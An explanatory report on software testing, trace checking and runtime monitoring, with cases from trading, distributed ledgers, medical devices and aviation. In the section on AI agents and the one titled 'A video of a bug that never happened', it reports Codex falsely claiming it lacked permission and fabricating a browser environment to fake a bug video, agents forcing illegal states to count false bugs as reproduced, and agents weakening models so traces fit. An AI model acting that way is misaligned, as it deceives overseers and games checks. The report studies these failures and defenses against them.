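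In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the setting on, which started Power Peg. In 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order.

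A property test could easily have found the mistake of 2005 by checking that the shares traded for an order never exceed the number ordered. A generator would create an order for, say, 100 shares, and a simulated exchange would fill it in pieces of 60 and 40. The faulty function would then send another order, and the test would fail. But nobody had a reason to test a function that had been out of use for two years. Measuring coverage would at least have shown that the servers contained code that no test ever ran.

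The 2012 mistake was in deployment. The new code handled orders correctly on the seven servers that had it, so even perfect tests of that code would have passed. A simulation could have found the danger only if its generator sometimes left a server on the old version. If one of the eight servers was out of date and each order was equally likely to go to any of them, a run with 20 orders would reach the outdated server 93% of the time. But someone would have had to think of testing mixed versions, and even TigerBeetle's developers, who test far more than most, hadn't written generated tests for upgrades.

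The same kind of simulation could have revealed the problem with Knight's attempted repair. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This left the old function on all eight servers, and more orders activated it.

Testing before release could not have caught other parts of the failure. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check an installation. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

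Knight could have limited the damage by checking the property during trading, as TigerBeetle does with its assertions. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have had to run separately from the router's code, because a check included in the July update would have been missing from the one server that needed it.

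### What the regulator requires

The SEC's market access rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to exchanges. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that are clearly wrong or duplicated. They must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

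The requirements in the order don't include a specific method of testing software, so a firm could meet them without a fuzzer, a property test or a simulator if its controls were reasonably designed for the risk. But the SEC did fault Knight for missing tests. It listed "controlled testing" among the basics of managing technology, and found that a written rule to retest Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the disconnected counter. The firm and its chief executive are responsible for complying, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The market access rule doesn't apply to a company that only supplies a payments database, so it doesn't require TigerBeetle to run its simulator.

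## Checking execution traces against a model

A seed can reproduce a failure only if the whole system runs inside a simulator. Most software doesn't, so developers have to record its behavior as it runs if they want to examine it later.

Recording everything a program does is impractical. A processor can carry out a billion instructions a second, and saving 8 bytes about each one would produce 8 GB a second, or about 29 TB an hour. *Record and replay* avoids saving nearly all of this data. A processor that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same points carries out the same instructions, so the recorder saves only the unpredictable inputs, such as data from the network and the exact moments when the operating system interrupted the program. To reconstruct the rest, a developer runs the program again with the saved inputs.

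One such recorder is rr, a free tool that began at Mozilla. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured it on five workloads in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*. Recording slowed four of them by a factor of 1.49 to 1.79. The fifth, which compiled a large program with eight parallel jobs, took 7.85 times as long, partly because rr runs only one thread at a time. For a set of Firefox's own tests, the recording took up 0.79 MB per second, about a ten-thousandth of the 8 GB. Running one thread at a time also hides the few bugs that appear only when changes to memory reach two processor cores in different orders.

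Even a perfect recording needs an oracle to determine whether the recorded behaviour is correct. A reader who doesn't know the add-up rule would see nothing wrong in the split function's trace. One such rule is rarely enough for a system of several machines, because whether a step is right depends on what all the machines did before it. A model can serve as the oracle instead, as it did in Quviq's tests for Volvo. A trace checker works from a log after the system has run, so unlike those tests, it doesn't choose the calls.

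### Microsoft's ledger

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is the software behind a Microsoft service for records that nobody should be able to alter. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers checked it. People wrote CCF's 63,000 lines of C++, so the case is evidence about human-written code.

CCF keeps a copy of its ledger on each of several machines, called nodes. One node, the leader, sends new entries to the others. Once a majority of nodes have an entry, it counts as *committed* and must never change. The method comes from Raft, a well-known published algorithm, but the developers had changed it so much that they were relying on an unproven algorithm.

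The developers described their version in TLA+, a language for modeling a system as a set of variables and *actions*. Each action defines when a step may happen and how it changes the variables. A program called TLC tries sequences of actions and reports any that break an invariant. This process, called *model checking*, tests the design. The C++ code could still differ from the design, so the developers also checked traces of the code against the model.

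They first added 15 log statements, which record every message a node sends or receives and every change in a node's role, such as becoming leader. The statements record the length of a node's ledger but not its contents, which would take up too much space.

Next they matched each kind of event to an action in the model. The code often did in one step what the model did in two, so they let the checker combine two actions. The logs didn't record lost messages, so they also let the checker treat messages as lost before any step.

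TLC then searched for a sequence of actions that agreed with the whole log. Many sequences may fit because of the unlogged events, but one is enough. Looking for just one instead of listing them all cut the time for one kind of trace from about an hour to less than a second.

If no sequence fitted, the developers looked at the longest partial match and the log line where it stopped. The fault could be in the logging, the matching of events to actions, the model or the code.

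### A trace that passes and one that fails

Suppose node A is the leader. For each of the other nodes, it keeps a count of the entries it knows that node has. In the model, an acceptance from node B can raise A's count for B, but a rejection leaves it unchanged. In this simplified trace, B lacks entries 1 and 2 when A first sends it entry 3:

| Line | Logged event | A's count for B in the code | In the model |
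|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends entry 3 twice | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B rejects both messages | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A receives one rejection | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A sends entries 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B accepts them | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | A receives the acceptance | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A receives the other rejection | 0 | 3 |

A trace that ends after line 6 passes. It doesn't show whether the second rejection was lost or is still on its way, but the model allows both. The full trace fails at line 7 because no action in the model lowers the count from 3 to 0, and no lost message could explain the drop.

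CCF had this mismatch. The developers changed one line of the model to allow the drop in a leader's estimate of the other nodes' progress, then ran TLC again and found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety rules. They turned the sequence into a 150-line test of the real code, which confirmed that a leader could treat entries as committed when it shouldn't. The drop looks harmless because a lower estimate should only make the leader more cautious.

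### Six bugs and what they cost to find

Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs in this part of CCF, all of which the developers fixed before any customer reported a problem. Five threatened the safety of committed entries, and the sixth could have left the system permanently stuck.

Trace checking led directly to the discovery of three of the bugs. In one, a node could delete entries that the ledger needed to preserve committed transactions. CCF's existing tests had already triggered this bug but did not detect it, because they checked only certain conditions at certain points. The trace checker compared every logged step with the model.

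Model checking found another bug after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. Two nodes could both become leader while the set of nodes was changing. The bug had never caused trouble because CCF's operators happened to add and remove machines one at a time.

The developers merged their first fix for a different bug after it passed all the tests. Months later, their work on trace checking led them to correct the model, and TLC then showed that the fix was unsafe. PatchBench found that AI-written patches can also pass tests and still be faulty.

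The logging took about a day. Getting most of the traces to pass took about two engineer-months, including time spent adding features to TLC. A second, simpler model, which covered only what customers can observe, took about a week. The developers had also tried a fuzzer on the same code but abandoned the prototype because it didn't generate interesting situations. It isn't clear how many of the six bugs a better fuzzer would have found in two months.

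### Monitors that run in flight

CCF's production version leaves out the detailed logging, so this kind of check is possible only during testing. A *runtime monitor* checks rules while a system operates and can raise an alarm or start a response. Knight Capital had no such check on the orders leaving its router.

NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and other vehicles in a language called Copilot, which is unrelated to the AI products of that name. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermostat monitor that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees and turns it off if the average is above 21. If four readings are 19.5 and a faulty sensor then gives 13, the average is still 18.2, so the monitor doesn't turn the heating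 on. Copilot translates the monitor into C code that has no loops and uses a fixed amount of memory, so it can't get stuck or gradually fill the memory.

A more serious monitor warns when a drone gets too close to another aircraft. The alarm goes off only when a horizontal and a vertical condition both hold, because an aircraft directly overhead may be thousands of feet up. The horizontal condition holds if the horizontal distance between the two is below a set limit or will fall below it within a set time. The vertical condition holds if their heights differ by less than a set amount or if they will soon be at the same height.

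NASA's Langley Research Center has flown Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

A monitor can have bugs too. Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the Copilot version. While developing it, they found several bugs in Copilot's translator, one of which gave the sign of 0 as 1. The proof doesn't show that the monitor checks the right rule. Dutle, Munoz and colleagues address part of that problem in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) by generating Copilot monitors from requirements in structured English, which engineers can read and correct without knowing Copilot.

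### AI that writes the model

Few projects can spare two engineer-months and a TLA+ expert. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could write the models for 11 real systems. One was the version of Raft in etcd, a database that many cloud systems depend on. The best AI-written model of etcd's Raft matched only 15% of the actions in the recorded traces. An agent that received traces but no code couldn't produce a model that ran properly.

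The researchers have since repeated the test with newer AI. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that the leading language models now score close to 100% for writing valid TLA+, but average about 46% for agreement with the traces and 41% for satisfying the invariants. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for language models given plain-language descriptions. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC.

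The AI often reproduced the textbook version of an algorithm instead of modeling the program. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote in an election replaces its old one. The model Claude Sonnet wrote kept both, as many textbooks do, so it included votes that ZooKeeper had discarded. Checking the traces against the model exposed the mistake, which a reviewer who knew the algorithm but not ZooKeeper's code could easily have missed.

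Several of the same researchers then built Specula, which gives coding agents this kind of feedback. Its agents read a system's code and bug reports, propose invariants, write the TLA+ model, add logging to the code and check the traces against the model (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). When a trace doesn't fit, the agents repair the model or the logging. TLC then searches the model for broken invariants, and the agents try to reproduce those failures in the real program.

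Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Checking the median system took 3.7 hours and cost $57, far less than the two engineer-months spent on CCF. The researchers reported 89 of the bugs, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs for at least five years. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs. Claude Code with the same model found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools, so the improvement came from the process around the model, including the traces.

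An agent whose task is to make the traces fit can cheat by weakening the model. If the model lets a node vote for any candidate at any time, every recorded election will fit, but so will an illegal one. People who write models by hand rarely do this. To catch it, Specula checks each repaired model against the system's safety rules, since a model that allows too much will usually break one of them. This check depends on having the right rules, which Specula's agents also write.

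### AI that reads the trace

An AI can also look for mistakes in a trace without being told what to look for. Erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code of a small program that used etcd, four traces of it and no properties. The program held a lease, a temporary claim that lapses unless the program keeps renewing it. Near the end, the traces looked like this:

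| Event | Revision number |
|---|---|
| the program cancels the lease | |
| etcd confirms the cancellation | 3 |
| the program receives notice of a successful renewal | 2 |

The last message is out of date, and a program that relied on it would act as if it still had the lease. The AI wrote a model and an invariant that ruled out such old messages, and TLC found the violation. The run cost about 30 cents. Erdem cautions that this is a single case and that a careful person would have noticed the revision number going backwards. Somebody had already reported the bug to etcd's developers, and Erdem wrote the program to reproduce it, so the AI only had to recognize a failure that was certain to be in the traces.

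Traces are less useful for repairing code than one might expect. The argument for them is that an AI without a trace has to work out every step of a run itself. If it gets each step right with probability 0.98, it gets 50 steps in a row right with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

A model can look up values in an execution trace when repairing a failure. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested whether traces helped with 1,014 failures that four Qwen models from 2024 hadn't managed to repair from error messages. The models repaired 299 when given a trace of one failing test, 261 when given traces of all the failing tests, and 227 when they started again from scratch with the same number of attempts as in the one-trace test.

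On a set of harder, algorithmic problems, traces led to 22 repairs out of 449 and starting again led to 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a trace helps when the mistake is a slip, such as a wrong condition. If the AI has misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, the trace accurately records the steps of a program whose approach is wrong.

Newer agents seem to need little execution detail. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested how well three AI models could locate faults. When given the choice, the agents used a debugger, which pauses a program and steps through it, in at most 6.2% of cases on altered programs. They preferred to run the program with small probes of their own or just read the code. Having the tools available raised the accuracy of two of the three models by 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, and encouraging them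 to use the debugger added at most 0.6 points more.

### Missing runs and altered timing

Checking traces tests only the behavior that occurred in recorded runs. When the SysMoBench researchers checked a model of an operating system lock, they got no result for one of its actions because no recorded run had used that part of the code. The same limit applied to CCF, whose tests reached thousands of different states of the code, while TLC explored about 100 million states of the model. TLC's search helps only with mistakes that the model shares with the code, so a bug that exists only in the C++ has to show up in a recorded run for trace checking to catch it.

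Logging can also change the run. Writing a log entry takes time, and even a tiny delay may keep two threads from colliding. A delay can also cause a collision. Specula added a pause to one thread to make a rare deadlock in GCC's library happen every time. A log statement in the wrong place could have hidden that deadlock. To disturb parallel programs less, Specula has each thread record when an operation started and finished, and the checker then looks for an order that fits.

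Many recordings also have gaps, because saving every value takes too many resources. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) proposes having a language model fill in missing links between steps, so a debugging tool can work backwards from an error to its cause. Developers can reasonably use this to find a bug, because they can check the answer against the code. But it would be a bad way to show that a system had behaved safely, because part of the record would be a guess.

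### A video of a bug that never happened

These checks assume that the trace accurately records what the software did. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had broken part of a user interface. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it didn't have permission to use that environment and offered a video from another browser set-up.

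The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, tried both versions by hand, and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce a fake bug.

Specula's researchers saw similar behavior when they replaced Opus 4.8 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents tried to reproduce 39 false bugs and correctly gave up on 33. For the other six, they forced the running system into an illegal state and counted the result as a success, although their instructions explicitly prohibited this. Opus 4.8 didn't do this in the same tests, but it would be unwise to rely on that for safety-critical software.

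Luu now has separate agents examine the video and the code that produced it, and finds that this reduces false reports. A stronger precaution is for someone else to make the recording, from a clean copy of the program and with tools the agent can't change. A trusted recorder alone isn't enough, because Codex's video may well have accurately recorded what happened in its browser. The deception was in the browser environment, and Luu discovered it only by running the real environment.

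## Healthcare: generated tests for medical device software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and much of its evidence comes from those companies. The FDA is in a similar position to Luu with Codex's video, because the party presenting the evidence also wants a particular verdict.

In February 2026 the FDA revised *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, its guidance on the security evidence that companies should submit. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) that the update mainly matched the guidance to a new quality-system rule. Under vulnerability testing, the FDA asks for "details and evidence" of tests with "malformed and unexpected inputs" and of "fuzz testing", along with scans for known weaknesses and analysis of the code. This list doesn't specify a number of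 runs, a coverage target or an oracle, and the recommendations aren't binding. The FDA also asks companies to report who did the testing and how independent the testers were of the designers.

These are security tests, which look for ways an attacker could disable or misuse a device, for example by making all of a hospital's bedside monitors restart at once. A device can pass them all and still give patients the wrong treatment. Software that works correctly can also be insecure, and the FDA says security controls need testing beyond the standard checks of whether software does its job.

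The FDA points out that the same bug can matter more as a security problem. A fault that ordinary users occasionally trigger may be acceptable, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. The rule of three doesn't help here because an attacker chooses the inputs.

### An insulin dose in the wrong units

A simple insulin calculator shows how a program can be robust and still be dangerous. Suppose someone with diabetes is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, and one unit of insulin covers 10 g. Their blood glucose is 180 mg/dL, their target is 100, and one unit lowers glucose by 40. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. The calculator adds the insulin for the meal to the insulin for the high reading, then subtracts what is still active:

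60/10 + (180 − 100)/40 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L instead, and 10 mmol/L is the same glucose level as 180 mg/dL. If the program receives the number 10 and treats it as mg/dL, it calculates

60/10 + (10 − 100)/40 − 1 = 6 − 2.25 − 1 = 2.75 units

The 2.75-unit dose is 4.25 units too small, which would leave the person's glucose about 170 mg/dL above the target. But the software doesn't crash, and 2.75 units is an ordinary dose.

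The obvious safety property is that a dose must never exceed a maximum, say 20 units. A better one for this bug is that changing the units must not change the dose. The table shows how the two properties deal with a mistake in either direction:

| Reading | Program treats it as | Dose | Never above 20 units | Same dose in either unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL | 7 | passes | passes |
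| 10 mmol/L | 10 mg/dL | 2.75 | passes | fails |
| 180 mg/dL | 180 mmol/L | 83.5 | fails | fails |

The second property can be checked without knowing the right dose, but the check needs a small tolerance. A meter that shows mmol/L to one decimal place can be off by 0.05, which changes this dose by about 0.02 units, so a test for exact equality would report a false positive.

A programmer might instead reject any reading below 20 mg/dL, because hardly anyone with glucose that low would be entering a meal. That check would stop the reading of 10, but not a reading of 25 mmol/L treated as 25 mg/dL. The true value is 450 mg/dL, which is dangerously high, and the dose would be about 3.1 units instead of 13.75.

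The units property can also miss errors. A calculator that failed to subtract the active insulin would give 8 units in both cases and pass. Catching this error requires another property, such as requiring each additional unit of active insulin to lower the dose by one unit until the dose reaches zero. Even this assumes that the program has the correct amount of active insulin.

### Eight bugs in a count of active insulin

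Trio is an open-source program that reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump. It has to calculate the active insulin from the pump's history, and its developers could test this calculation against the old version when they rewrote the dosing algorithm from JavaScript into Swift. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions ran side by side for eight users between March and December 2025, with only the old version controlling the pumps. This was differential testing with recorded real-life inputs instead of generated ones, and it is the best-documented case in this report of large-scale testing on medical software.

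| Part of the algorithm | Runs | Runs where the versions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Active insulin | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
| Meals | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |
| Dose | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |
| Sensitivity to insulin | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |

The old version's count of active insulin had eight bugs. One accounted for 99.7% of the differences in that count, and the other seven together accounted for about four differences. Ordinary use rarely triggers those seven, so a generator that deliberately produced unusual pump histories would probably have tested them much better.

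The main bug dropped some of the pump's records. In one simulated day based on a real case, the pump had received an order to stop its background supply of insulin. The old version lost the record of that order and counted the usual amount as delivered. It then miscalculated the person's sensitivity to insulin and eventually ordered an extra half unit, which the new version correctly left out.

OpenAPS, another open-source system, has all eight bugs, and iAPS has seven, because they run the same algorithm for active insulin. Comparing either one with the old version of Trio would therefore have missed nearly all of the bugs.

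Ignoring small differences isn't safe either. In another simulated case, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in one value led the old version to forecast a glucose level of 223 mg/dL and the new version to forecast 140 mg/dL. The old version gave more insulin as a result, although the effect of the meal it was responding to was nearly over.

Fixing a bug can also be dangerous. People adjust Trio's settings over weeks until their glucose looks right, so their settings may compensate for a bug they don't know about. Once a developer removes the bug, the same settings can cause an overdose. Screven and colleagues fixed the count of active insulin anyway, because everything else depends on it. In the parts that only estimate values such as insulin sensitivity, they deliberately kept most of the old behavior, including confirmed bugs.

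To check whether the fixes were safe overall, the researchers ran both versions on 30 simulated patients with randomly timed meals. Each version kept glucose in the target range 84.9% of the time. At least 99% of the paired glucose values fell within the two lowest-risk zones of a chart that doctors use to compare glucose readings, meeting the researchers' test for equivalence.

This is reassuring for Trio's users, but it also means that good glucose control is weak evidence that the code is correct, since the old version controlled glucose just as well with eight bugs in its most basic calculation. The same caution applies to *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ren, 2022), which simulated faults based on recalls and accidents reported to the FDA. It found that OpenAPS kept simulated glucose in a safe range 93.49% of the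 time and concluded that the controllers were resilient.

The Trio study's sample of eight people is small, and runs a few minutes apart in the same person are far from independent, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the total of 736,480. The simulator was an open-source version of the one the FDA accepts. The study doesn't describe either version of Trio as AI-written.

### Fuzzing scans and patient files

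There is little evidence from fuzzing medical software, and most of it concerns security. Much of it involves DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. *SnapFuzz* (2022) tests a faster fuzzer for network programs on targets including a DICOM image server. A million runs on that server took 2 hours 7 minutes, compared with 17 hours 35 minutes for an earlier fuzzer, AFLNet. SnapFuzz also exposed a bug that AFLNet had triggered but failed to report because the error signal never reached it.

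*Finding Bug-Inducing Program Environments* (2023) reports a more serious bug in DCMTK, a widely used DICOM library. The program compared text that had no end marker, so it read past the text into adjacent memory, and an attacker could use this to see private data. Each study used medical software to test a new fuzzer and did not set out to measure how reliable such software is. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a review of DICOM security research, calls the field fragmented and cites one fuzzing study.

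Some attacks don't depend on bugs that a fuzzer could find. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirsky and colleagues added and removed signs of lung cancer in DICOM images. Nothing in such an image should make a program crash. In another experiment, Dameff and colleagues read and altered messages in HL7, a standard that hospitals use to exchange patient records. They could do this because HL7's design had no security features, so even a bug-free server would have accepted the altered messages.

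Drug-dosing software is closer to the insulin example. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes Tucuxi-CDSS, which helps doctors set a patient's dose. Its developers wrote a fuzzer that starts with a valid file about an invented patient and damages it, for instance by making a date impossible or removing a unit of measurement. The fuzzer exposed errors in how the program read malformed files, and the developers corrected each one. It detected crashes automatically and logged everything else for a person to examine. The developers checked whole results by hand, using prepared cases for one cancer drug. If a missing unit had led to a plausible but wrong dose, the fuzzer alone would not have reported it.

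None of these studies fuzzed an infusion pump or a server for FHIR, the newer standard for exchanging health records, so their results may not apply to either. A pump's behavior depends on the order in which a nurse presses its buttons, so testing one would require sequences of calls like those Quviq generated for Volvo.

### What the Therac-25's operators typed

The order and timing of an operator's actions were critical in the Therac-25 accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, and this beam hit a metal target before anything reached the patient. If that beam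 came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

In 1986, a software bug in a radiation therapy machine led to the deaths of two patients in Tyler, Texas. Both times, the operator typed X for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back, changed it to E for electrons and finished within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

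A different bug caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator prepared a treatment, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not 0. The counter was a single byte, which goes from 255 back to 0, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient.

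Generated sequences of operator actions could have exposed both bugs. The property to test is that the beam never comes on unless the turntable is in the right position for it. The generator would need to produce corrections as well as clean entries, and to vary the pauses between them. If it finished each correction at a random moment within a minute, about 13% of the changes from X-ray to electrons would fall within the eight seconds. For the counter, a button press at a random moment has a 1 in 256 chance of coming when the check is skipped. Ten presses would find the bug about 4% of the time, and 1,000 would find it 98% of the time. With a simulated clock, neither test would take long.

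The manufacturer claimed 2,700 hours of testing, but this turned out to mean 2,700 hours of use. Experienced operators doing routine treatments produce poor test inputs. The University of Chicago found that students produced better ones on the Therac-20, an older machine with the same editing bug. Its fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class started, then not at all for months. A physicist there traced this to new students, who made many kinds of mistakes and edited the screen in unusual ways.

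The students blew some fuses, but nobody received an overdose, because the Therac-20 had separate hardware that stopped the beam. The Therac-25's designers had left this hardware out and relied on software. Testing could not have corrected that decision, but a test that found one fatal bug might have made them reconsider it.

Other failures were also in the design. In Tyler, the screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the machine let the operator continue by pressing a single key, as its designers had intended. The overdose also overwhelmed the machine's radiation sensors, so the display showed an underdose. A simulator with perfect sensors would not have reproduced this. Nobody established with certainty what caused some of the earlier overdoses, so it's impossible to say how many of the six overdoses such tests would have prevented.

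The Therac-25 is also an unusually favorable case for generated tests. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as requirements that overlook a situation, and few come from coding mistakes.

### AI-written code in authorized devices

By late 2026, there was little public evidence about AI-written code in authorized medical devices. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that the FDA will accept such code, and names a dozen authorized devices to show how the agency adapted to earlier changes in software development. It doesn't identify any of them as containing AI-written code, and its one worked example, a heart failure detector, is hypothetical. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so it had good reason to name a real case if it knew of one.

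Some medical devices may still contain AI-written code. Innolitics says that the FDA never sees a device's code, only the documents and test results that describe it, so an outsider may have no way to tell whether AI wrote it. Alvamed's *AI-Accelerated Development, FDA-Ready Evidence* describes a manufacturer that had used AI to write part of its software and documentation. The company wanted to know whether it had to disclose this in a 510(k), the application for a device similar to one already on the market.

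Figures about "AI medical devices" refer to devices with AI inside them, not devices whose software was written by AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) counts the devices with AI inside them that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. One example of such a device is UpDoc, a language model that gives patients instructions within limits set by their doctor. The app developer Topflight Apps reports that the FDA cleared it under an existing category for drug-dose calculators. The hundreds of public comments described in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) are also about AI inside devices. Figures of this kind can include a device whose ordinary code was written entirely by people and leave out an insulin calculator written entirely by AI, if the calculator doesn't use AI when it runs.

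Innolitics recommends keeping the AI-written core and building a wrapper around it that rejects bad input, catches errors and checks that the output is within expected limits. The wrong insulin dose could get through all three checks, because 10 is a valid number, no error occurs and 2.75 units is within the limits. Innolitics also requires a review of every change, even if the tests pass.

### What IEC 62304 would require

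IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It dates from 2006 and the IEC last amended it in 2015, so it has no special rules for AI-written code. It divides software into three classes according to the worst harm a failure could contribute to. Class A covers software that can't lead to an unacceptable risk, class B covers possible minor injury, and class C covers possible death or serious injury. An insulin dosing program would normally belong in class C.

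When a manufacturer chooses the software's safety class, it must assume that the software will fail. No number of passing tests can therefore lower the class, but an independent safeguard outside the software can. The Therac-20's hardware could count as such a safeguard. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware, so its software would clearly be class C.

For every class, the manufacturer must be able to trace each requirement to the tests that check it and to any risk it controls. For class C, the development plan must also list the standards, methods and tools, presumably including any coding agent. The testing company LDRA says manufacturers must also evaluate whether the test procedures are correct. For a property-based test, somebody would have to examine the property and the generator. The standard's acceptance criteria for small units of code include the order of events, the handling of faults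 and behavior at boundaries, all of which generated tests can check.

The standard's category "software of unknown provenance" covers ready-made components and older code without adequate development records. Code that an AI agent writes specifically for a device isn't ready-made, and the standard doesn't allow a manufacturer to put a device's whole software system in this category. An old AI-written prototype without records might qualify as a component, but the manufacturer would still have to manage its risks.

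The Johner Institute, a consultancy that specializes in medical device rules, thinks a new edition may not be published until 2029. It reported in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another.

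## Aviation: what testing can show about very rare failures

While makers of medical devices have to assume that their software will fail, aircraft manufacturers have to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable. In practice, this means no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet flies 100 million hours, and a system that only just meets the target has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing catastrophically in that time. With ten such systems on each aircraft, the fleet could expect one catastrophic failure.

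### Three billion hours without a failure

By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour. One computer running day and night would need about 342,000 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before failing. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

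| Copies tested at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

In 1993 fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini asked instead what a failure-free test says about the future. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

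t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 90% chance that the whole fleet completes its 100 million hours without a failure, the program would first need 900 million hours of failure-free testing. A tester who already had strong reasons to trust the program could do less testing, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons, not the test.

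Fixing bugs during testing helps only to a limited extent, because the common bugs turn up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. If that error were catastrophic, a single such fault would make the failure rate 23 times the target.

Running several programs and taking a vote doesn't help much either. Knight and Leveson's students and the AI agents that repeated their experiment made many of the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that programs can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on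 one input in a million, but they actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000.

### A million hours of simulation every hour

Computers are much cheaper now. If 10,000 simulators each run at 100 times real speed, they complete a million flight hours every hour and all 3 billion in 125 days.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the oracle are completely trustworthy.

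A small calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that their simulator reproduces every condition that affects the software. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, it leaves out something that would make the software fail once in a million hours. This doubt alone contributes

0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

failures per hour to the expected rate, which is the entire target of one in a billion. Another 125 days of simulation wouldn't reduce it, because the missing condition would be missing from those runs too.

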